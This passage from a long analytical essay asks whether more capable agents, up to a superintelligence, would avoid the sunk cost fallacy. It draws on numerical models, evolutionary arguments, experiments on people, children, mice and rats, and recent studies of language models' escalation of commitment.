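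Gwern replied that he had thought of illustrating this with a simple AI that avoids the fallacy by constantly switching tasks. A commenter objected that an AI wouldn't need a sunk cost effect, because it would act optimally just by maximising expected utility. In the commenter's example, an agent is two hours into task A, a five-hour job that pays $200, when it discovers task B, a five-hour job that pays $300. Finishing A pays $200 for three more hours, or about $67 an hour. B pays $60 an hour, so the agent stays with A.

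This agent gives no weight to the two hours it has spent, but those hours have shortened the remaining work. If B had appeared at the start, A would have paid only $40 an hour and the agent would have chosen B. It would switch to B at any time in the first hour and 40 minutes, and stay with A after that. An observer would record a sunk cost effect, as with the two half-built bridges.

The hourly comparison also assumes that the agent can make good use of the time it saves. Finishing A takes two hours less than doing B. If the agent can do only one of the tasks and would earn nothing in those two hours, it should take B and the $300. Staying with A is better only if the spare time is worth more than $50 an hour.

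Gwern answered that "simply maximize expected utility" hides a great deal of complexity and intelligence. He accepted that a longer horizon, more computing power or more data can always rescue a simple AI, but doubted that such models correspond to the real world. When someone pointed out that the AI might learn something valuable from a task, the reply was that expected utility already includes this. That is true, but the agent still has to work out how valuable the learning is.

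### A program that rarely finishes anything

Gwern's essay sketches a program that overestimates new projects. It always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, and never seems to finish anything because better opportunities keep appearing. He gives no numbers, but in a numerical version the program can go wrong even if its estimates are right on average.

Every project takes five periods and is worth 10, but only if finished. The agent learns a project's value after working on it for one period. At the end of each period, the agent receives five new offers and estimates the value of each, with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation 5. It then picks the project with the highest value per remaining period, much as the LessWrong commenter compared dollars per hour.

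After one period, the current project is worth 10/4 = 2.5 for each period left. A new offer takes five periods, so the agent switches if the offer's estimated value is above 12.5. The chance that all five offers fall short of that is 0.158. After two periods, the threshold rises to 16.7, and the chance that no offer exceeds it is 0.620. After three, the threshold is 25 and the chance is 0.993, and after four, practically no offer can exceed the threshold. The agent therefore finishes a project with probability 0.158 × 0.620 × 0.993, or about one time in ten.

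An agent that finished every project it started would earn 2 per period. This one needs about 15 periods for each project it completes, so it earns 0.67 per period. In 100 periods, it starts about 69 projects and finishes fewer than seven, although no offer is actually better than the project the agent abandons for it.

The trouble comes from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates. Each estimate is accurate on average, but the best of five looks as if it is worth 15.8 on average, because the agent tends to pick the one it has overestimated most. It doesn't overestimate its current project in this way, because it already knows what that project is worth. Gwern quotes someone with this problem, who kept dropping old projects for new ones because he thought he should ignore sunk costs, but found it odd that his ideas were always getting better.

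The agent does much better with a crude rule of persistence, such as adding a bonus to the value of its current project for every period it has already spent on it.

| Bonus per period spent | Projects finished | Periods needed per finished project | Earnings per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14.9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 41% | 6.4 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 82% | 5.2 | 1.91 |

The agent already accounts for the shorter time remaining, so the bonus makes it count past spending as a reason in itself. The agent commits the sunk cost fallacy and nearly triples its earnings.

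But the agent doesn't need to track its spending to get this benefit. With a flat bonus of 5 for the current project, the agent finishes 81 per cent of its projects. Almost all of the gain comes from being harder to distract. Either bonus would also make the agent miss some real opportunities. After one period, it would turn down an offer that it correctly estimated at 18, even though the new project would yield 3.6 per period and the current one yields 2.5.

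### Discounting the estimates

A better agent would correct its estimates using what it already knows. If it knows that every project is worth 10, it knows that an estimate of 16 is 6 too high. It should treat each offer as worth 10, or 2 per period. The current project is always worth at least 2.5 per remaining period, so the agent never switches. It earns the full 2 per period without any rule of persistence.

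When projects do differ, the agent should discount its estimates only partly. Suppose that true values vary around 10 with a standard deviation of s, that the errors still have a standard deviation of 5, and that both follow a normal distribution. Given an estimate e, the agent should then expect the project to be worth

10 + w(e − 10), where w = s²/(s² + 25).

If s is 5, then w is one half, and an offer that looks worth 20 is probably worth about 15. An agent that has spent one period on its current project should then switch, because 15/5 = 3 is more than 2.5. If s is 1, the same offer is probably worth about 10.4, and the agent should stay. An agent with the bonus of 5 would switch in both cases, because the bonus is the same however reliable the estimates are.

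The agent has to learn the average and the spread, and in this example it could do so quickly. It would keep starting projects that looked worth about 16 and finding after one period that they were worth 10, and a handful of these results would be enough to make it doubt its estimates. More data, one of the remedies on Gwern's list, would therefore work. It would work more slowly if the agent could learn what a project was worth only by finishing it, because an agent that seldom finishes projects has few results with which to correct its estimates.

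The estimate of the current project may be unreliable too. Gwern quotes an argument about someone who paid $10 for a film ticket and now feels that seeing the film would be worth −$5, perhaps because of tiredness or a heavy meal. If the old and new estimates are equally trustworthy, the person should average them, get $2.50, and go. The price matters only as evidence of how much the person valued the film earlier, as it did for the forgetful investors.

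### The cost of changing course

Switching projects often takes work. Suppose that task B pays $350 instead of $300, which comes to $70 an hour. The agent should then leave A. But if the agent needs half an hour to set up for B, it would earn $350 in 5.5 hours, or about $64 an hour, and should stay with A. Gwern points out more generally that the more work it takes to switch, the less often an agent should do it.

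This follows the textbook rule, because the half-hour is still in the future. The time the agent spent setting up for A is sunk, but setting up for B would take a similar amount of time. People who learn to ignore sunk costs could easily ignore both. An agent that forgot to count the time needed to switch would switch too often, and a habit of persisting would partly correct the mistake.

Comparing projects also takes time. If the agent in the numerical example spends a quarter of a period on each comparison, making four comparisons during a project adds one period to the work. Since no offer is actually better, the agent gains nothing from them, even if it discounts every estimate correctly.

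One commenter in the LessWrong discussion drew on the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's distinction between two states of mind. People who are choosing a goal weigh the options fairly accurately. Once they have chosen, they think more about how to carry out the decision and less about whether it was right. The commenter suggested that people tempted by sunk costs should ask whether this is a good time to reconsider. It may be if circumstances have changed or the project now requires a new commitment. If they decided carefully at the start and are now busy with the details, it may be better to trust the earlier decision.

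An agent that followed this advice would often stay with a project when a slightly better one was available. It would do so whether it had spent 10 or 1,000, provided nothing else differed, so it wouldn't be honouring sunk costs.

### Persistence as a way of learning

Persisting with a mistake might also teach an agent not to repeat it. Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, studies an agent that makes a first decision, learns something about the state of the world, and can then either adjust or stick to its decision regardless. Sticking to it lowers the agent's payoff, but it also makes bad first decisions more painful, which Höffler compares to "self-punishment". Agents that adapt by doing more of what has worked well therefore give up bad first decisions sooner.

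Suppose a good first decision earns 10 points, and a bad one earns 8 if the agent adjusts afterwards but only 4 if it doesn't. Half of a population starts with each decision, and each half then grows in proportion to its points. After five rounds, agents that started with the bad decision make up 25 per cent of the population if they adjust, but only 1 per cent if they persist.

Even so, the persistent population is always smaller, because those who make the good decision multiply equally fast in both populations, while those who make the bad one multiply more slowly if they persist. Höffler reaches the same conclusion in his model, and infers that animals can never benefit from the fallacy in this sense. He finds a benefit only for risk-averse people, when the wrong first decision very occasionally leads to an extremely low payoff. They can be better off because they learned quickly to avoid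 that decision.

Gwern summarizes a 2008 version of Höffler's paper as saying that people give up some of their gains to learn faster. He adds that it is hard to learn what choices are worth if one keeps abandoning them before seeing how they turn out. This differs from Höffler's mechanism, in which agents learn faster because they lose more when they fail.

Neither mechanism gives a highly capable agent much reason to honour sunk costs. An agent that can compare 8 with 10 doesn't need to reduce the 8 to 4 to notice the difference. If finishing would teach it something useful, it can add the value of that lesson to the value of continuing. An attempt that loses 6 on average is worth making if it provides information worth 10, whether the agent has already spent 50 or 500. Gwern also quotes the psychologists Bornstein and Chapman, who studied this defence of persistence in 1995 and wondered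 why an agent couldn't abandon the failed plan and still learn to think more carefully next time.

### Errors that offset each other

Nozick's concertgoer uses a habit he already has. In *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, Eswaran and Neary (2013) suggest that natural selection gave people the habit of carrying on with things they have invested in because it protected them from their own impatience.

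In a simplified version of their model, a farmer has cleared and sown a field. If he now puts in l units of effort, the crop will be worth 4√l, and each unit of effort really reduces his net gain by 1. His best choice is to put in 4 units, for a crop worth 8 and a net gain of 4. Before he starts this work, he gets the chance to take something worth 3.5 immediately, with no effort, but only if he abandons the field.

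He should refuse. But the older, more impulsive parts of his brain discount the crop and the work it requires by a quarter, because both are in the future. Continuing therefore feels worth only 3, so he gives in.

Suppose instead that each unit of effort feels like only 0.8 units. He then plans to put in 6.25 units, more than he should, for a crop worth 10. This seems to leave him 5 better off, or 3.75 after a quarter is taken off for his impatience, so he resists the temptation. His true gain is 10 − 6.25 = 3.75.

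| Farmer | How much continuing seems worth | What he does | What he really gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, feels the true cost of effort | 3 | Takes the 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Impatient, underestimates effort | 3.75 | Continues | 3.75 |
| Patient, underestimates effort | 5 | Continues | 3.75 |
| Patient, feels the true cost of effort | 4 | Continues | 4 |

Learning to judge effort correctly would make an impatient farmer worse off but a patient one better off. Eswaran and Neary prove more generally that, when temptations vary in size, natural selection would make effort after an investment feel easier than it is. If people never gave in to temptation, judging that effort accurately would be best.

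They say that the rational mind would see this undervaluing of effort as honouring sunk costs. Their model doesn't quite explain the sunk cost effect, though, because that requires people to persist more after investing more, and they acknowledge that they can't establish this link. In their own numerical example, effort feels less demanding at first as the investment grows, then more demanding again. The model also shows only that selection could have produced the habit, not that it did.

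Other errors could play the same part. One LessWrong commenter thought that people need the sunk cost fallacy because they get bored, and that an AI that didn't get bored wouldn't need it. Gwern suggests that overconfidence about one's own projects may usefully counteract impatience, so people might be better off not correcting it. This applies only to projects already under way, because overconfidence about new projects ruins the program that keeps switching.

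That program's combination of errors resembles one in *The Endowment Effect as a Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2014), which models barter of the kind common in prehistoric societies. The endowment effect makes people overvalue what they already own, so they trade too little. The winner's curse makes them trade too much, because they don't allow for what the other side's willingness to trade reveals about the goods. In the model, the two biases can evolve together and offset each other perfectly, so everyone trades as if they were rational. The switching program similarly fails to allow for how it selects its best offer, and a bonus for the current project makes up for much of that failure.

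The order in which an agent corrects its errors can therefore matter. With a bonus of 5 for each period spent, the program earns 1.91 per period. If it removes the bonus first, while still taking its estimates at face value, its earnings fall to 0.67. If it learns to discount its estimates first, its earnings rise to 2, and it can then remove the bonus without losing anything.

A programmer in the LessWrong discussion compared this to a program in which one bug reverses a list and another reverses it back, so fixing only one of them breaks the program. Another commenter said that project managers learn to make accurate predictions before they learn to cancel failing projects, and thought this was the right order.

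A self-improving agent of the kind Omohundro describes could make this mistake if it tested each repair separately. It would find that dropping the bonus lowered its earnings, and might conclude that honouring sunk costs was good for it, even if the bonus helped only because of some other fault. To avoid this, it would have to ask why the bonus helped, or test several changes together.

Some participants distrusted this way of defending biases. One pointed out that people can find an evolutionary advantage in almost any human habit, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if the habits evolution gave us were also the best for our present goals. Another argued that once we know what benefit an error brings, we can get that benefit without the error. Someone replied that the benefit might come only with the error. For the farmer it doesn't, since he does best with neither error. But if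 he can't change his impatience, he is better off keeping both.

### What greater capability changes

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computation. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of bounded rationality because he wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules often lead to better decisions than theoretically optimal procedures. Such rules work by exploiting regularities in the agent's surroundings, so a rule that does well in one setting can do badly in another.

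More computing power makes some of these rules unnecessary. People need rules of thumb to play chess but not noughts and crosses, because they can work through the smaller game completely. A powerful enough agent could do the same with many ordinary human projects.

On harder problems, extra computing power may not help much. An agent that can either keep its current project or take one of five offers has six options each period. That makes 7,776 sequences of choices over five periods and more than 3,000 trillion over twenty. If the agent checked every sequence, a computer a thousand times faster would let it look fewer than four periods further ahead in the same time. The agent would do better to find a shortcut, as the agent that discounts its estimates does.

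An increase in capability can even bring back a problem that an earlier increase had solved. Suppose that the switching program becomes five times as accurate, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5. It still has no bonus and still treats its estimates as exact, but it now finishes 97 per cent of its projects. If it also becomes much better at finding opportunities, and considers 500 offers each period instead of five, it finishes only 4 per cent, which is less than the original program did. With so many offers, there is nearly always one that it overestimates by enough to make it switch.

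Discounting the estimates would also solve this, as long as the agent knew how much to discount them. For routine projects, a superintelligence would probably have a long record to learn from. On problems nobody had ever solved, it would have much less evidence, and it might not know how valuable a typical approach was or how far its first impressions could mislead it. A very capable agent is more likely to work on such problems, since it can solve the easier ones quickly. For these, it might still need a rough rule about when to persist.

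A superintelligence that used a simple rule to decide when to abandon a project would have little reason to make the rule favor projects it had already spent more on. It could instead give every new approach a month before comparing it with the alternatives, so that it learned something about each one before abandoning it. An agent with that rule would be most committed to a project when it had spent almost nothing on it, and free to leave once it had spent more, which is the opposite of the sunk cost effect.

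## What tests of people and animals show

If intelligence helps an agent ignore sunk costs, more intelligent people should be less influenced by them than other people are, and people should be less influenced by them than mice are. Researchers have looked for both differences, but they have found it difficult to show even that past investment affects behaviour.

### Theatre tickets and treasure islands

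Arkes and Blumer ran the best-known field experiment at the Ohio University Theater in the 1982–83 season. Sixty people came to the ticket window and asked for a season ticket, which normally cost $15. The seller charged each of them $15, $13 or $8 at random and explained any discount as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used.

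| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The buyers had decided to subscribe before they learned the price, so this experiment is close to the test with two copies of an agent. Those who had paid full price used significantly more tickets than either discount group in the first half of the season, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the second half. The money saved probably doesn't explain the first-half difference, since a $2 discount came to about six cents a week.

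The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Gwern quotes a criticism of the theatre study that Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues made in an earlier draft of *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (2007). They object that the tests assume everyone except the couples decided independently whether to attend, though friends may well have gone together. They also knew of no replication. They are wrong to complain that Arkes and Blumer don't explain why they split the season in half. Arkes and Blumer say they thought the discounts might matter more in one half than in the other. But when Arkes and Blumer analysed both halves together, they found no significant effect of price, and no significant difference in its effect between the halves.

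The tests for the first half were also one-tailed, so they could detect only a difference in the expected direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither difference would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level. People who saved $7 also used as many tickets as people who saved $2, although a larger saving should have had a larger effect. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing, because theatres seldom run promotions for shows that sell out. Assigning prices at random doesn't rule out that explanation.

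Friedman and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another. The move turned out to be either cheap or expensive. Players couldn't recover this cost after they arrived, so it shouldn't have affected how long they kept digging. The experimenters varied eleven features of the game, such as whether players saw an island's value on arrival or had to discover it by digging. They found a "surprisingly small" sunk cost effect, and most changes made little difference to it.

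By contrast, a 2005 meta-analysis by Wang and Keil, which Gwern cites, found a large sunk cost effect across 20 experiments, especially when the project involved information technology. Results varied across the experiments by more than chance would explain, so it matters how an experimenter asks the question.

### Imaginary money

In many of the other experiments, people say what they would do in a story. In one by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. Although they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan.

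Arkes and Blumer also tried a version in which the students had won a free trip and could take either one. This time 44 of 86 (51 per cent) chose Michigan, the more expensive trip, compared with 54 per cent when the students had paid. Arkes and Blumer treat the comparison as a test of whether the effect is stronger when people's own money is at stake. But it also casts doubt on the original question, because many students may have assumed that a $100 trip must be better than a $50 one, whatever the story said about their own tastes.

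Another story produced a far bigger difference. In one version, 48 students imagined running an airline company that was building a plane radar couldn't detect, although a competitor already had a better one. Of these students, 41 would spend the last $1 million of the $10 million budget to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 students would spend $1 million to start such a plane.

Arkes and Blumer realised that a $1 million plane might be worse than a $10 million one, so they asked another 60 students about starting a $10 million plane. Again only 10 agreed, but this group would have had to spend $10 million to get what the first group could get for $1 million. Neither comparison keeps both the plane's quality and the remaining cost the same, and the half-built bridges show why that matters. Gwern lists several later experiments in which a project's closeness to completion mattered more than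 the amount already invested.

Arkes and Blumer used the ski question to test whether studying economics lessens the sunk cost effect. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs in their lectures and textbook that term, 33 per cent chose the more expensive trip. Among psychology students, 32 per cent of those who had taken economics chose it, as did 36 per cent of those who hadn't. Arkes and Blumer conclude that general instruction in economics doesn't lessen the effect.

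The groups were so small that the results are compatible with the economics course having cut the rate by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as much as 14. If students chose Michigan because they took price as a sign of quality, a lecture on sunk costs gave them no reason to change their answer. Gwern reports that, in other studies, students quickly learned to answer sunk cost questions correctly but applied little of what they learned in their own lives.

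### Intelligence tests

According to Gwern, the ability to avoid sunk costs has little correlation with intelligence. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) and Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007) tested people on several common errors of judgement, and IQ hardly predicted who avoided the sunk cost error. Strough and colleagues (2008) studied 75 college-age people and found the effect of IQ was small or not statistically significant.

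These results may reveal more about the questionnaires than about intelligence. A scale is reliable if its questions agree about who is more prone to the error. Gwern describes the reliability of the sunk cost scales used by Parker, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin as "almost uselessly low". An unreliable scale hides correlations, because much of the variation in its scores is noise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

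Baron and colleagues put two sunk cost questions to children in 1993, and the answers correlated at 0.17. A scale made of those two questions would have a reliability of about 0.29, where 1 is perfect. If the IQ test had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.4 between the scale and intelligence would appear as about 0.2, which isn't statistically significant in a sample of 75. Raising the scale's reliability to 0.8 would take about twenty such questions. The true correlation may still be close to zero, but a short scale can't establish that.

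Questionnaires can also make the correlation look too strong. Gwern suspects that intelligent people are more likely to have learned the answer economists consider right, and to give it. People's answers may differ from what they do. In two studies of insecticide-treated bed nets in Africa, people who had paid for a net used it no more than people who had received one free. In one of these studies, the same households did honour sunk costs in their answers to hypothetical questions.

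Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also asked people about 34 signs of bad decisions, such as missing a flight, bouncing a cheque or filing for bankruptcy. After they controlled for decision-making style, the correlation between these signs and sunk cost answers was only 0.13. The sunk cost scale's unreliability would weaken this correlation too, so the low figure doesn't show that honouring sunk costs is harmless.

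### A lottery that people had worked for

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, recruited 528 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants in the main group counted letters in blocks of Latin text, with a minute for each block, and 268 of them did well enough to earn a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to exchange it for one with a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. The new ticket was better for anyone who wanted the money, whatever their attitude to risk, but 62 people, or 23 per cent, kept the old one.

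Another 197 people received the worse ticket without working for it, and 14 of them (7 per cent) kept it. A further 25 chose between the two tickets, and all took the better one. Ronayne and colleagues attribute the 7 per cent to the endowment effect and the remaining 16 percentage points to having worked for the ticket.

Carelessness could also explain the 7 per cent. If 7 per cent of people picked the worse ticket by accident, there would still be about a one in six chance that nobody in a group of 25 did so. Carelessness is much less likely to explain the 23 per cent. The work could have tired people out and made them more careless, but those who had done it scored no worse than the others on the tests that followed.

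These tests measured several abilities, including cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting answer before giving it. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who scored one standard deviation above average on cognitive reflection, higher than about 84 per cent of people, were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely than average to keep the worse ticket.

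Verbal reasoning, which Ronayne and colleagues used as a measure of accumulated knowledge, made a difference of 17 to 18 points. Scores on abstract shape-pattern puzzles, which depend more on reasoning through unfamiliar problems, also predicted the choice when analyzed alone. But the two sets of scores were strongly correlated, and the puzzle scores added almost nothing to the prediction once the analysis included verbal reasoning.

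Ronayne and colleagues infer that people avoid the sunk cost effect mainly by noticing that they need to think, since the thinking itself is easy. This is plausible, because it doesn't take a high IQ to see that 20 per cent is better than 10. It also fits several experiments that Gwern cites, in which the effect disappeared when someone spelled out the cost of continuing. Gwern concludes that people who honour sunk costs have often failed to think about the project's value, rather than overvalued it.

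But the analysis of ability covers only people who had worked for their ticket. The more able people in this group were less likely to keep a bad ticket, but they might have been better at spotting one even if they had done no work. To show that they honour sunk costs less, one would need to show that the work influenced them less, by comparing the effect of ability in this group with its effect among people given a free ticket. Only 14 of those given a free ticket kept it, so the comparison would be very imprecise.

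Ronayne and colleagues also built a scale from eight hypothetical questions, which they recommend as a substitute for an experiment. Its correlation with whether people actually kept the worse ticket was 0.26. A correlation with a yes-or-no choice can't be very high, but this one leaves most of the variation unexplained. Scores on the cognitive reflection test predicted scores on the scale better than the scale predicted the real choice. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because people who are good at tests may be good at questionnaires in general.

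Haita-Falah (2017) used a complicated investment task to study sunk costs and cognitive ability, but Ronayne and colleagues point to evidence that participants may not have understood it. If so, a link with ability could reflect differences in how well people understood the task rather than in whether they honoured sunk costs.

### Children and older adults

Contrary to what one might expect, Arkes and the psychologist Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that there were no clear cases of the sunk cost effect in animals and that young children avoided it better than adults. Gwern quotes their explanation that adults apply the rule "Don't waste" to situations where it doesn't belong. On this view, making the mistake takes some sophistication, because people first have to learn the rule.

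Webley and Plaisier (1997) told children two stories about a merry-go-round ride. In one, a child had lost a ticket, and in the other, a child had lost the price of a ticket before buying one. Both were left with no ticket and the same amount of money. Most of the older participants would buy a ticket after losing the money but not after losing a ticket, while the youngest, aged five and six, would usually buy one in either case.

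The older children treated past spending as relevant, but it made them less willing to continue, as if the ride would now cost twice as much. This mistake is the reverse of the sunk cost effect, so the younger children's better answers don't show that they would resist that effect.

Studies with more direct questions about persistence found instead that older people did better, or that age made no difference. Baron and colleagues put one of Arkes and Blumer's questions to 101 children between five and twelve. About 30 per cent honoured the sunk cost, another 30 per cent were unsure, and age made no difference. In Klaczynski and Cottrell (2004), correct answers rose with age, from 16 per cent in the youngest group to 37 per cent among adults. Gwern thinks that Arkes and Ayton were probably wrong about children, and the later evidence supports him.

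The improvement seems to continue into old age. In studies by Strough and colleagues in 2008 and 2011, people over 60 were better at ignoring sunk costs than people of college age. People usually get slower at abstract puzzles with age, while their knowledge holds up much better. The result fits the lottery experiment's finding that knowledge predicts the choice better than skill at puzzles, and it suggests that raw reasoning power alone doesn't remove the bias.

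### Parents and their young

Biologists encountered the sunk cost fallacy, which they call the Concorde fallacy, when they tried to explain why animals desert their young. In 1972 Robert Trivers proposed that fathers desert more readily than mothers because they have invested less. Four years later, Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle pointed out that this reasoning commits the fallacy. Parents do often favour older offspring, in which they have invested more, but older offspring also need less further care.

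A parent that ignored the past would therefore still favour the older brood, just as the agent with two half-built bridges finishes the one that needs less money. The same reasoning applies to savannah sparrows, which defend their nests more fiercely as hatching approaches.

Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) changed the size of mouse litters to separate the effect of past care from that of the pups' present value. On the eighth day after birth, they introduced a male intruder and observed how vigorously each mother defended her pups. Gwern quotes Arkes and Ayton's account of the experiment.

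| Pups the mother had cared for | Pups present when the intruder arrived | How she defended them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Less vigorously |
| 8 | 4, because four had gone 3 to 4 hours earlier | Less vigorously |
| 8 | 8 | More vigorously |
| 8 | 8, after four had gone for 10 minutes and come back | More vigorously |

The two groups of mothers with four pups didn't differ in how protective they were, although one had cared for twice as many. The mothers responded to their current litter, as an agent that ignored sunk costs would. The group whose pups were returned serves as a control, making it unlikely that the disturbance itself made mothers less protective.

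Results from other animals are harder to interpret. Female digger wasps store food in burrows, and two wasps sometimes fight over the same burrow. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) found that a wasp fought harder the more food she had brought herself, regardless of how much the burrow held in total. Arkes and Ayton reply that a wasp can't count the total and only knows what she has carried. If so, her own effort is her best evidence of the burrow's worth, much as Baliga and Ely's forgetful investors use the starting cost to judge a project's worth. Cichlid fish that have bred successfully fight predators harder, but they may just be healthier.

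None of this behaviour has to involve reasoning about costs. Natural selection could have made mother mice defend large litters more fiercely, and a mother would then make the right choice without considering the alternatives. Animals can therefore avoid the sunk cost fallacy because their decision-making is too simple to produce it.

### Waiting for a treat

*Sensitivity to “sunk costs” in mice, rats, and humans* (Sweis, Abram and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct challenge to the claim that animals avoid the sunk-cost error. The researchers gave mice, rats and people similar tasks in which they had limited time and had to decide how long to wait for rewards. The rodents waited for treats, and the people waited for videos to download. The experiments included 32 mice. Earlier work on rodents and birds had given inconsistent results, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Both Mice and Men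 Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans*.

All three species became more determined to stay the longer they had waited. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the rodents kept waiting, however much of the wait remained, even when they knew that a better treat was available. The study's abstract, which appears in MindBlog's *When persistence doesn't pay* (2018), adds that only time spent after an initial decision had this effect, not time spent considering an offer. The researchers concluded that, across species, the effect comes from a process separate from deliberation.

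Later work has disputed what this pattern means. Impatient subjects leave early, so those that have waited a long time tend to be the ones that wanted the reward most. Statisticians call this attrition bias.

For example, suppose that a mouse is very keen on the treat in half of its trials and only mildly interested in the other half. In every five seconds of waiting, it has a 10 per cent chance of giving up if it is keen and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't, however long it has already waited.

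| Seconds already waited | Share of remaining trials in which the mouse is keen | Chance that it leaves in the next five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 64% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 19% |
| 15 | 85% | 16% |

An observer who couldn't see how keen the mouse was would find that it grew more persistent as it waited. This would be true even if the observer compared only trials with the same time left to wait.

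Redish, Sweis and colleagues (2021) reply in *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans on the Restaurant Row* that attrition biases alone can't explain the results. Attrition could still explain part of them, and the size of the true effect matters for any comparison between species.

The finding about the first stage doesn't settle the matter either. A keen mouse would accept an offer quickly, so the mice that took a long time to decide would be less keen, and attrition would not make them look more persistent.

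A cleaner experiment would make subjects wait either 0 or 15 seconds, chosen at random, and then allow them to leave when they all had 10 seconds left to wait. Nobody could drop out early, so the two groups should be equally keen. But the subjects wouldn't have chosen to spend the time. Ronayne and colleagues think responsibility for the cost matters, and suggest that a weakness of the treasure game is that players didn't control how much they paid.

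If the effect is similar in all three species, that counts against the idea that greater intelligence removes it. People can understand an explanation of sunk costs and mice can't, yet both waited in much the same way. But videos are a minor reward, so the people had little reason to think hard about their choices. They may have relied on habits that they share with mice but would have set aside if a lot of money had been at stake.

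### From human variation to a superintelligence

The lottery experiment is the best evidence that ability helps, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation. If each extra standard deviation of cognitive reflection cut the rate by 11.5 percentage points, the rate would fall from 23 per cent to zero at two standard deviations above average. About one person in forty is that reflective, and it would be surprising if none of them ever kept a bad ticket, so the curve presumably flattens somewhere. Whether it approaches zero or levels off at, say, 5 per cent matters little within the human range but would matter a great deal for an agent far beyond it.

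The people in these studies are also much more like each other than like a superintelligence. Nearly all of them grew up among people who disapprove of waste, and many may want to look consistent, as Doody suggests. If such a desire causes the sunk cost effect, cleverer people could have that desire as strongly as anyone else, and a machine might not have it at all. A near-zero correlation between intelligence and the effect in people would then be no evidence that a superintelligence would honour sunk costs. A strong correlation would be only slightly more informative, because it might come from education or from practice at noticing trick questions.

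Most importantly, no person or mouse in these experiments could inspect and rewrite the rule behind its own choices. Omohundro's argument depends on an agent doing that. People who still honour sunk costs after a term of economics have heard that this is a mistake, but they can't directly remove the habit.

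## What tests of language models show

Language models are trained to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes many people spending more on something failing because of what they have already spent, and many economists explaining why they shouldn't, so it is hard to guess which a model will reproduce. In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), researchers asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether it would leave a casino table where it had lost money. One answer was to stay, and the first reason listed was that it had "already invested $500 in chips".

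A single answer doesn't show how often this happens, and the reason a model gives may not be the real one. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which models explained their answers without mentioning the cues that had influenced them. To learn whether past spending affects a model, researchers have to vary only the spending, as in the test with two copies of an agent.

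### A model as an investor

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, adapting a 1970s experiment by Barry Staw. In Staw's experiment, people gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen that division themselves.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive who put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the executive learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows the average amount the model gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

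| Who made the first choice | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and did so slightly more when it had chosen them itself. This is the reverse of what Staw found in people. The difference may come from the instructions, because the model was warned that its job depended on sound judgement only when it had made the first choice. The study tests the effect of responsibility but not of the amount already spent, which was $10 million in every trial.

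In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. After bad results, the model never supported reinvesting, but it supported switching in only 12.6 per cent of cases. After good results, it supported reinvesting in 5.6 per cent of cases and switching in 85.8 per cent. An adviser that usually supports abandoning a successful division but rarely a failing one isn't reasoning well about the future, however it treats past investments. Barkett and colleagues count the second study as evidence of rational cost-benefit reasoning, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

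The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment. When they decided as equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 cases, or 99.2 per cent. When one decided and the other only advised, they escalated in 115 of 249 cases, or 46.2 per cent. The paper also lists the average share that each group gave to the consumer products division as 0.462 and 0.992. These figures repeat the escalation rates and can't produce the paper's overall average of 0.487. The significance test matches the case counts, so the mistake is probably in the averages.

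If the counts are right, how the copies deliberated made a very large difference to escalation. Past spending was the same in both groups, so it can't explain why copies deliberating as equals escalated more. One possible explanation is that they agreed with each other too readily.

In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one of two divisions for over twenty years. That division was now declining while the other was improving. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and might lose his job. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget, and it gave that division at least 60 per cent in nearly all of the 2,000 trials.

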